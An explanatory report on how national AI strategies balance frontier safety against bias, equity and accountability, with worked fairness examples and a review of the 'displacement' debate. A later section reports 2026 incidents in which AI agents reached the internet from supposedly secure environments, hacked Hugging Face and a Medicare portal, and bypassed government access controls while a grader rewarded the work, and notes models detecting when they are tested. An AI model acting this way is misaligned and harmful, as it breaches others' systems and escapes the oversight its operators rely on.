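# How national AI strategies weigh safety against bias, equity and accountability

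## National AI strategies and what they mean by safety, bias, equity and accountability

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's aims for artificial intelligence (AI) and the money, institutions and laws meant to achieve them. Canada and Finland had strategies in 2017, and Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom followed in 2018. Most strategies promise both growth and protection from harm. They differ in which harms get staff and money, and people have argued about that choice since 2023. Critics say governments have come to treat "AI safety" as protection against severe risks from the most capable models, including mass casualties, the failure of major infrastructure, loss of control over AI and even human extinction. They argue that governments give these risks attention, money and legal force at the expense of harms AI already causes, such as discriminatory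 decisions and wrongful denial of benefits. This report calls that argument the displacement claim. Others reply that the two agendas need not compete, or that governments now put growth and security ahead of both. The dispute is hard to follow without fixed definitions, because governments use most of its main terms in more than one way.

### What a strategy can and cannot do

In *An overview of national AI strategies and policies*, Galindo, Perset and Sheeka (2021) surveyed early strategies for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. They found that governments were funding research institutes and networks, favouring sectors such as health care, transport, energy and farming, and buying AI systems for public services. Governments also used their strategies to assign responsibility for AI policy. France co-ordinated it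 from the prime minister's office, Singapore created a national AI office, and Germany took advice from a Data Ethics Commission.

A strategy can also announce a law, which may take years to come into effect. In 2018 the European Commission made "an appropriate legal and ethical framework" one of three priorities for AI (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021, *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'*). An expert group wrote non-binding ethics guidelines in 2019, and the Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021. The Act's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, nearly seven years after the Commission set its priorities.

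A national AI strategy does not bind anyone by itself. A company that ignores one breaks no law, a new government can drop it, and a ministry given a leading role gets no extra money until a budget provides it. The White House issued three executive orders alongside its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and the orders, rather than the plan, instructed federal agencies. *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter in the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), accordingly treats published strategies as evidence of "policy intent rather than actual progress". The usual gap is funding. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who rank governments' readiness for AI at the consultancy Oxford Insights, find that more and more countries have a long-term direction but many of them lack dedicated AI funding.

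The number of countries with a strategy depends on what one counts. Antoine and Chalmers (2026), in *How countries write their AI futures*, analysed 56 countries with a flagship strategy in x.Machina, a catalogue of AI policy documents that they co-founded. That figure is best read as a minimum. For comparison, Iida and colleagues rank 195 countries. In March 2025 the OECD's database, OECD.AI's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), held more than 1,000 policy initiatives from 69 countries and territories and the EU, but an initiative may be a grant scheme or an advisory council rather than a strategy. In 2021 it held about 620 initiatives from just over 60 countries, so most of its growth has come from countries already in it adding policies.

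A country's place on Antoine and Chalmers' map can depend on which document is used. For the United States, they used the 2025 Action Plan, and they note that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere. Nearly all OECD countries also have a separate strategy for their government's own use of AI, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), and 30 of 36 have at least one institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector.

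### Three meanings of "safety"

In its broadest policy use, safety means protection from any harm an AI system might cause, whether a car misreads a junction, a diagnosis misses a tumour or software wrongly stops a family's benefits. The AI principles that OECD governments adopted in 2019 fit this use, since they call for systems that are robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycles. So does Australia's guidance, which Probasco and Curlee (2023) compared with that of four allies in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)*. The Australian guidance groups safety with reliability and treats a safe system as one that works as intended. Discrimination could count as a safety failure under this definition, but governments tend to list it separately. In 2019, for example, the EU's expert group made "technical robustness and safety" and "diversity, non-discrimination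 and fairness" separate items in its list of seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

Frontier safety is much narrower and deals with severe risks from the most capable AI models, such as help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or a system that its operators can no longer control. The government bodies most closely tied to this work are AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, sometimes before release, and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other countries followed, including Japan and Singapore. These institutes are not regulators. The British and American ones began by testing models under voluntary agreements with developers and had no power to stop a release.

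The remaining sense of safety is national security, which concerns the state and its adversaries. In the American documents that Probasco and Curlee read, safety is closely tied to security vulnerabilities and malicious use. This overlaps with frontier safety, since testing whether a model can help someone build a pathogen serves both. But a model that escapes its developers' control is a frontier safety problem even if no adversary is involved. Fear of a rival's lead is a security concern that may push a government to build faster and test less.

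Because the word "safety" covers all of this, a government can shift from one meaning to another without announcing it. If a minister promises new money for "AI safety", a charity for people who lost benefits because of faulty software will expect a share, as will a biosecurity laboratory and the intelligence services. The minister can spend the whole sum on any one of them and still keep the promise as worded. The shift is easier to notice when the name changes too. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US government turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

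Comparisons between countries can also hide the ambiguity. Antoine and Chalmers scored each strategy on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate), none of which is safety. Their scores help show how far a government stresses ethics and rules over growth, but they don't directly measure whether it is more worried about bioweapons or about benefits software.

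### Algorithmic bias, with a worked example

Algorithmic bias means systematic, unjustified differences in how an AI system treats or affects groups of people. For example, a hiring tool might screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women and shortlist 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.67. Since 1978, US employment agencies have applied the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. To reach 0.8, the tool would have needed to shortlist 240 women.

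An auditor can run this test with four numbers and no access to the software. The test does not show whether a gap is justified. The gap may come from a requirement that the job really demands, and a ratio above 0.8 may still conceal a gap that nobody can defend. The test is also unreliable for small numbers. Shortlisting three men out of ten and two women out of ten also gives a ratio of 0.67, but one more woman on the shortlist would close the gap. When most people pass, the ratio can look reassuring despite a large difference in rejection rates. If a tool lets through 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, yet the tool rejects women at five times the rate of men. An acceptable average for all women may hide poor results for women over 50, and the test does not count people who were put off applying by the job advertisement.

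The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks the right people. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants of each sex are qualified, and the tool shortlists exactly the 300 qualified men but chooses 300 women at random. The ratio is a perfect 1.0, but the tool has shortlisted only about 90 of the 300 qualified women.

Demanding equal accuracy as well as equal rates may not fix this, because reasonable standards of fairness can contradict one another. Probasco and Curlee recall the 2016 dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and the company Northpointe over an algorithm that supported bail and sentencing decisions in the United States. They disagreed partly over whether a fair tool is one whose predictions are equally good across races or one whose errors fall equally across races. In a made-up example of the conflict, 50 of the 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, compared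 with 20 of the 100 in another. A tool flags 80% of the future reoffenders in each group as high risk, and 80% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It therefore wrongly flags 20% of those who will not reoffend in the first group (10 of 50), but only 5% in the second (4 of 80).

| | Group with 50 reoffenders | Group with 20 reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
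| False flags | 10 | 4 |
| People who will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of them falsely flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the group with more reoffenders. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes, no adjustment can make the reliability of its flags, the rate of false flags and the rate of missed reoffenders all equal across the groups. Somebody has to decide which inequality to accept, on grounds other than statistics.

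Allied governments define fairness in AI differently. Probasco and Curlee compared guidance from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only Japan names characteristics to protect, including age, gender, nationality, race and religion. Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal departments leaves discrimination out of its account of fairness and relies on procedure: an impartial decision-maker, no undue delay, a right to be heard and a right to reasons. A Canadian official could therefore meet the directive's fairness standard by giving every rejected applicant reasons and a hearing, whatever the ratio of men to women among those rejected. Canada is also the only one of the five that gives the people affected no part in judging whether a system is fair. Probasco and Curlee do not regard these as serious disagreements, but they worry that the differences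 will become entrenched once governments base detailed rules on them.

### Equity within and between countries

Equity is a fair distribution of AI's benefits, its harms and the power to make decisions about it. Within a country, equity depends on whether the people who bear the errors of a hiring tool or a benefits system also gain from it and have a say in its use.

Between countries, equity concerns gaps in access, capacity and influence. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), in *Seeing Around the Bend*, puts use of generative AI at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South in early 2026, with the gap widening. Capacity is more uneven than use. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 85 state-backed AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, 41 in North America, eight in Latin America and the Caribbean, three in the Middle East and North Africa and two in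 South Asia. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, have no part in shaping international norms for AI, according to AZERTAC, Azerbaijan's state news agency.

This gap extends to the strategies themselves. UNCTAD notes in training material on its 2025 technology report that few developing countries have one, though that is changing, and emerging economies produced more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024. Reducing inequity between countries does not necessarily reduce it within them. A government that builds a national supercomputer may narrow the gap with richer countries while its own welfare office still uses software that wrongly refuses poor applicants.

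### Accountability

Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain its conduct to others who can impose consequences. One can check whether a policy provides it by asking who must answer, to whom, and with what sanction. Under the OECD principles, organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate AI systems should be accountable for the systems' proper functioning. This wording identifies very broadly who must answer, but does not specify to whom or with what sanction.

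Countries' guidance covers different parts of accountability. All five governments in Probasco and Curlee's comparison want a human to be responsible when an AI system does harm, but only two specify who that is when a public agency uses the system. Canada names the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, and Britain makes data protection officers responsible for data risks. Australia's voluntary principles provide for a timely process and possible compensation. The EU's AI Act covers every part, making companies answer to public authorities that can fine them. The 2021 draft set the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide turnover or 30 million euros, and the final law raised it to 7% or 35 million euros for the most serious breaches.

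A woman rejected by a hiring tool would want to know whether the employer or the software supplier must explain the decision to her. If each can refer her to the other, neither is accountable, whatever principles they have signed. Similarly, an institute that tests a frontier model and reports its findings only to the developer may well make the model safer, but nobody outside can then hold the developer accountable.

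### A short timeline

From 2017 to 2022 governments mostly wrote AI principles. By 2019 researchers had found 84 public and private documents on AI ethics, which converged on transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. Safety was one item on such lists and usually meant a technical property of a product. In 2021 Roberts and colleagues argued that the EU paid too little attention to systemic risk, such as the polarisation of public debate, because it concentrated on harm to individuals from particular systems.

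Frontier safety became a central concern in 2023 and 2024. The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and a second followed in Seoul in May 2024. The safety institutes were set up in the same months.

Governments have put growth, sovereignty and security first in AI policy since 2025. In January of that year, the US government rescinded earlier AI directives with the stated aim of American dominance. The title of the Paris summit in February included "Action" but not "safety". Iida and colleagues describe stronger calls for AI sovereignty, a state's ability to decide for itself how AI is built, used and governed. In December 2025, the United States and several partners signed the Pax Silica Declaration on supply chains for chips and other AI hardware.

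The periods overlap, and laws have not simply tracked changes in national strategies. Texas enacted a law in June 2025 banning AI uses that discriminate against protected classes, and it took effect in 2026. EU duties for providers of general-purpose models, including the assessment of systemic risks, began to apply in August 2025. In September, California's governor signed a law that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.

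## The case that safety agendas push fairness aside

The claim that safety agendas push fairness aside spread in the spring of 2023, in response to an open letter. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with severe risks from technology, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objected that the letter focused on imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms that companies were already causing. They listed the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power among a few people. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wanted regulation to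 make companies document their training data and to hold the builders of AI systems, rather than the systems themselves, accountable for the outputs.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies how AI affects society, said the same letter distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for work on racial and gender bias in face-analysis software, applied the claim to governments, arguing in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023) that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Buolamwini's examples of existing harms were systems that wrongly mark people as criminal suspects and self-driving cars that track pedestrians badly. In *AI's False Gods* (2025), the AI Now Institute wrote that concerns about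 existential risk, which in this debate usually means human extinction, had "often eclipsed the long list of material harms" from corporate control of AI. The science writer Philip Ball repeated the argument in a September 2026 headline, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

### The claim without the scepticism

These critics disagree about whether severe risks are real. Gebru and colleagues called digital minds "imaginary", a view that has become harder to maintain as models have grown more capable. The claim that safety agendas displace fairness doesn't depend on that view. Buolamwini does not oppose efforts to prevent fatal AI systems, and recommends a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper for the Berlin rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp also say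 they take long-term risks seriously.

Critics of safety agendas object to how longtermists rank risks. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. To compare two policies, they multiply the chance of each outcome by the number of people it would affect, including people not yet born. Suppose a government can fund either a programme that is certain to save 10,000 lives or one that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If ministers count only the 8 billion people now alive, the second programme saves 8,000 lives on average, so they choose the first. If they also count a trillion people who might live later, the second saves about a million lives, a hundred times as many as the first. But nobody can measure how much a programme reduces the risk of extinction. If the true reduction were one in a billion, the first programme would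 save more lives, even with the trillion included.

Loi and colleagues reject both steps of this calculation. They argue that experts' probabilities for an unprecedented event are personal judgments, unlike the observed frequencies of a coin toss, and that dignity and other things that human rights protect do not belong in such a sum. They also suspect that the method favours risks that are easy to model. Rights violations could erode democracy and leave governments unable to co-operate against a later catastrophe, but longtermists give that path less attention than they give a machine with the wrong goals. Loi and colleagues accept that work on present accountability and on long-term safety could inform each other, but they think this fails in practice because "one framework is designed to override the other".

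This is the most careful version of the claim, but it applies only where governments reason like strict longtermists. A minister who fears an AI-assisted epidemic within ten years is thinking of people already alive. If the chance of disaster is large, the case for preventing it doesn't depend on counting future generations. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half put the chance of extinction, or of similarly permanent disempowerment, at 10% or more. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance means an expected 800 million killed or permanently disempowered. By Loi and colleagues' own standard, both the survey answers and their description of extinction as a "low-probability" event are personal judgments.

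Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) base the case on a literature review, *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. The team, mostly at the Alan Turing Institute in London, collected 167 academic papers on the risks and harms of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products such as chatbots. They sorted the risks into 14 categories affecting individuals, society or the natural world, and found that a substantial group of papers dealt with bias and discrimination. They contrasted this literature with the British AI safety summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, in which they saw narrow technical talk of safety and speculation about catastrophe, and called the difference a "visibility gap". However, their review left out policy documents, so their account of the governance agendas is an interpretation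 and not a count.

### Attention

Critics usually assert that one concern displaces another without explaining how. Their texts suggest at least five mechanisms, and a researcher would look for evidence of each in a different place.

The most familiar argument is that safety competes with fairness for attention. Ministers and parliamentary committees have limited time for AI, and severe risks compete well for it because famous scientists warn about them and everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Discrimination reaches ministers as a series of disputed cases, each with an employer or department that denies it. Loi and colleagues use the phrase "illusion of neutrality" to describe how politicians who talk about catastrophe can avoid quarrels over who should bear the burdens of AI now. Burrell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, cites an older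 version of the argument, made by the researchers Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell in 2010. They argued that technologists' fixation on a future "just around the corner" distracts people from the present and excuses technologists from responsibility for it.

If this mechanism were at work, governments would spend less time on present harms as they spent more on severe risks. Suppose a committee held six hearings on benefits software in one year and two the next, while hearings on frontier models went from none to eight. That would be evidence of displacement, unless a scandal had inflated the first year's figure. If the committee still held six hearings on benefits software in the second year, it would have done more work on AI overall without displacing any. Survey experiments can test whether ordinary readers lose interest in present harms, but not whether committees spend less time on them.

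The AI Now Institute's best-known example is ambiguous evidence that safety agendas push fairness aside. During the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, said in a speech that some threats were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". AI Now Institute researchers read the speech as a rebuke to a summit dominated by existential risk. But the speech also brought faulty and discriminatory systems to the attention of the world's press in the week when it was most focused on AI.

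### Money and staff

Loi and colleagues cite three examples of funding for AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed $336 million to safety research. OpenAI has offered grants for research on controlling "superhuman" systems, and Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with governments, companies and philanthropists. This funding shows what the funders care about, but not that anyone took the money from work on fairness. Open Philanthropy grew out of a charity evaluator and might otherwise have spent its $336 million on global health.

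Work on AI bias can receive a smaller share of funding without losing any money. Suppose a government spends £10 million a year on AI bias and nothing on frontier safety, then adds £90 million for frontier safety the next year. The share for bias drops from 100% to 10%, but the bias team still has £10 million. A critic can object that the government should have divided the new money differently, but that objection is about priorities and would apply equally if the £90 million had gone to roads. Frontier safety displaces bias work in the strict sense only if the bias team would have received more had the government not taken up frontier safety.

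Staff may be a tighter constraint than money. If a government employs a dozen people who can test a complex model and assigns eight of them to biological weapons, a larger grant won't quickly replace them. Evidence that safety work takes staff from fairness work would be transfers between teams, unfilled posts at equality and data protection regulators, and postponed audits. Loi and colleagues found fewer research openings on societal impacts than on speculative scenarios in job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in late August 2025. This is weaker evidence, because they describe it as a qualitative inspection and it covers two companies rather than any government.

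### The meaning of "risk"

A government can also push discrimination aside without cutting anything, by leaving it out of the definition of risk. In her speech, Harris defined AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, called this smart politics but warned that the label "AI safety" might still narrow the debate and change which remedies seem available.

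A safety agenda could push fairness aside through its choice of what to monitor. Suppose a ministry sets up an AI safety unit and officials limit its monitoring to events above a threshold, such as those that could kill thousands of people. Suppose also that benefits software wrongly refuses one claim in 200 at an agency that handles 2 million claims a year. None of the 10,000 wrongful refusals is a catastrophe, so the unit never tests the software, and the officials who write the next national strategy have little official evidence of a problem. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues note the underlying difficulty that small harms can accumulate across a society and remain hard to trace.

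The remedy officials seek depends on how they define safety. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues give the example of a company that finds racial bias in its software for screening job applicants. Policymakers and civil society may see a violation of rights, while the company may see a risk to its reputation. If officials adopt a technical definition of safety, they will ask for a better model. A rejected applicant may want an explanation, a new decision or compensation, but a better model provides none of these to people already turned down.

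This mechanism is easier to document than a shift in attention, because governments write definitions down. Researchers can compare successive risk registers, the mandates of safety institutes and the tests they run. If discrimination disappears from all of these and no other body takes it up, the critics are right. But a safety institute's narrow mandate may just reflect a division of labour if an equality regulator has the task of addressing discrimination and the powers to do it.

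### Whose expertise counts

The fourth mechanism is the choice of advisers. If the main danger is that a model will escape human control, ministers will want advisers who understand how models work. According to the AI Now Institute, the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, has turned technical specialists into authorities on fields where they have no experience. The institute contrasts these specialists with nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI and parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms. Trade unions and rights groups made a similar complaint in an open letter before the Bletchley summit.

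As evidence, the institute notes that companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic set or helped to develop safety standards at the British and American AI safety institutes. Loi and colleagues trace influence through Max Katz, whom a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy placed in the office of US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy, including a series of "Insight Forums" with outside experts.

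Both examples show access, but showing displacement would also require knowing who advised before and whether the advice changed. Advisory board membership lists, the witnesses at hearings and the works that strategies cite would help. Evidence that machine-learning researchers had replaced discrimination lawyers would support the critics. So would evidence that the lawyers stayed but the strategy ignored their advice, although that is much harder to detect.

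### What companies stand to gain

The last mechanism is companies' self-interest. Loi and colleagues argue that discussing superintelligence costs a firm little, because its profits are safe unless such a system escapes control, at which point profits would no longer matter. Liability for a discriminatory product costs money this year. Gebru told Fortune (2023) that a builder who describes a model as super-powerful and unpredictable can also blame the tool for what it does. In 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, similarly called Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model "a marketing post", according to the institute.

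Alexander replies that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the company leaders now giving these warnings gave them before they had companies. This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but even sincere and accurate warnings could help the companies' business.

Lobbying records are better evidence of what companies want than guesses about their motives. If companies preferred rules about future models to liability for current products, they should support those rules and resist that liability. In 2024 California considered a rule about future models, SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the industry fought it. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then said that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed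 it. The AI Now Institute cites the episode as evidence that the industry's support for safety was shallow, and notes that within fifteen months OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a modest safety provision. But the episode also counts against the idea that companies use binding frontier rules to avoid liability for current products. It fits a narrower claim, that they welcome voluntary commitments and resist binding rules of either kind.

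SB 813, a later Californian bill, comes closer to what the critics fear. As the AI Now Institute described it in 2025, the bill would let firms certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defence when sued for harm. A safety procedure would then directly weaken an injured person's legal remedy.

### Does the argument hold?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the claim its most systematic test in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology*. They noticed that critics had made the claim mainly in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, so they rebuilt it as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms of current AI. For each alleged effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk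 of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both | Not necessarily; investment could help with both kinds of risk |
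| Technology executives dominate debate and urge self-regulation | Partly; academics, politicians and civil society also take part | Their existing power and money explain it better | Possibly, but companies in many industries behave this way |
| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they also play down current harms |
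| Politicians write laws about future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Their examples for the last two rows are concrete. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased images in 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline, which suggests that present harms worry firms when their brand is at stake. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. If they are right, the company probably did not want everyone to discuss those risks. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

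Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", though they concede there could be "some distraction". For instance, someone worried about bias may want to clean a model's training data, while someone worried about extinction may think that useless. They also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so there is reason to check their examples, but most of their reasoning holds up.

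Swoboda and colleagues ask whether talk of extinction *caused* executives to dominate policy debate, and rightly say that executives were already powerful. But defenders of the claim need only show that this talk gave executives more influence than they would otherwise have had. The four effects also barely cover one mechanism described above, public money and staff, and omit another, a change in the official meaning of risk. A government could therefore pass every test in the table and still remove discrimination from its safety institute's mandate.

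The table omits better evidence against the critics, which Swoboda and colleagues mention elsewhere. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserve full attention, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the Bletchley summit's focus on existential threats. So some companies have made the displacement argument themselves, which they would have little reason to do if talk of future catastrophe always served the industry.

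The comparison with climate policy supports Swoboda and colleagues' argument less. They say that an international summit on AI will naturally stress global dangers, much as climate summits put warming ahead of habitat loss. But habitat loss has its own UN convention and summits. A narrow agenda at one meeting is harmless only if the excluded problem can be taken up in another forum of comparable standing.

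The critics' best reply is that institutions can be diverted even when the public is not. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Google searches, and the number of searches is not fixed. A person who starts to worry about extinction can still worry about benefits software, and may even read more about both. But a team of 20 officials cannot take on tests for biological weapons and audit as many welfare systems as before unless the government hires more staff. Governments can do that, as Swoboda and colleagues would point out, because budgets are not fixed either. Steady public interest does not show whether they did, so settling the question requires evidence from particular ministries.

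## The case for giving severe risks their own institutions

Supporters of AI safety institutes argue that a specialised body with a narrow remit is a good way to handle severe risks. Some harms from AI would be so vast and so hard to reverse that governments must prevent even the first one. No existing regulator has that job, and testing for these harms takes rare skills, secure facilities and access to models that companies have not released. If 20 officials cannot both test whether models help people make biological weapons and audit welfare software, a government can give the two jobs to different officials. If ministers fund the new body with new money, it need not take anything from work on discrimination.

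### What the International AI Safety Report covers

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a regular scientific review of such harms. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), draws on research published before December 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the project. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Britain's renamed AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat, but the writers control the content and make no policy recommendations.

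Bengio and colleagues have the firmest evidence on cyberattacks. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent, a system that acts on a computer with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues don't know how far practical obstacles would still stop that novice. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, but found that models more often detected when they were being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. They say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may turn out useless or harmful, while rules that wait for proof may come too late.

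The 2026 edition has no section on algorithmic bias. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They acknowledge in a footnote that the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

| Topic with its own section | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control | Yes | Yes |
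| Fake content, manipulation, reliability, jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Human autonomy, including dependence on AI companions | No | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | No |
| Privacy, copyright, the environment | Yes | No |
| The global divide in AI research, market concentration | Yes | No |

The new scope still includes job losses and loneliness among users of companion apps, so it does not separate severe harms from moderate ones. Bengio and colleagues say they concentrated on the areas that scientists understand least. By that test, they should arguably have dropped AI-generated scams and fake sexual images too, since they describe these harms as well documented, although they add that data on their prevalence remain limited.

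They also say that other bodies cover the broader concerns, such as a UN panel of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs. According to UN India's *AI explained*, the panel's preliminary report of July 2026 concluded that AI without safeguards could deepen inequality and threaten human rights. But the panel devoted its first thematic brief, in September, to a break-in by AI agents, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). No international scientific review yet covers bias in as much depth as loss of control.

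### Misbehaving agents and broken ciphers

The break-in happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although its written reasoning repeatedly raised the question of whether this was ethical. Developers train agents to repeat what graders reward, and the AI model OpenAI used to grade this agent's work marked some of its responses as correct.

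The best-documented case is an OpenAI agent's breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it the next day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email and three months after the breach itself.

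According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, three conditions for loss of control came together in a real system that summer: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict severe loss of control. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, which is broader than the definition Bengio and colleagues used in February, limited to cases with no clear way to regain control. The 2026 incidents are much better evidence for loss of control in the panel's sense than in the narrower one.

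AI has also begun to find flaws in the mathematics that protects data. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two attacks that researchers discovered with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this attack took 60 hours to find and halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and that each discovery cost about $100,000. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the number of steps needed to break it from about 2<sup>128</sup> to 2<sup>64</sup>, a factor of 18 billion billion. The other attack works on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and neither attack affected any system in use.

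By December, AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, according to a joint statement by three US government bodies reported in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The statement said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography.

These events make it hard to dismiss severe risks as speculation, because the mechanisms that safety researchers warned about now operate outside the laboratory. The damage so far is small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records, so by OpenAI's account, a family that loses its benefits through a software error has suffered more than any Medicare patient did from the agent's actions. The weight governments should give to larger harms still depends on how likely those harms are.

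### A worked example of expected harm

Suppose, for illustration, that benefits software wrongly refuses 10,000 people a year and each loses £3,000, for a total of £30 million. Suppose also that an AI-assisted attack on the power grid would cost £100 billion. The expected yearly cost of such an attack is £100 billion multiplied by the chance of one in any year.

| Assumed chance of the attack each year | Expected yearly cost of the attack | Yearly cost of wrongful refusals | Larger harm |
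|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £100 million | £30 million | The attack |
| 1 in 10,000 | £10 million | £30 million | Wrongful refusals |

The ranking flips when the chance of an attack is about 1 in 3,300. Two ministers who agree on every other number can still disagree about which harm is worse if they estimate that chance differently. The ranking also depends on their values. If a minister counts each pound lost by a poor family as four pounds, the refusals cost £120 million and outrank the attack even when the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000.

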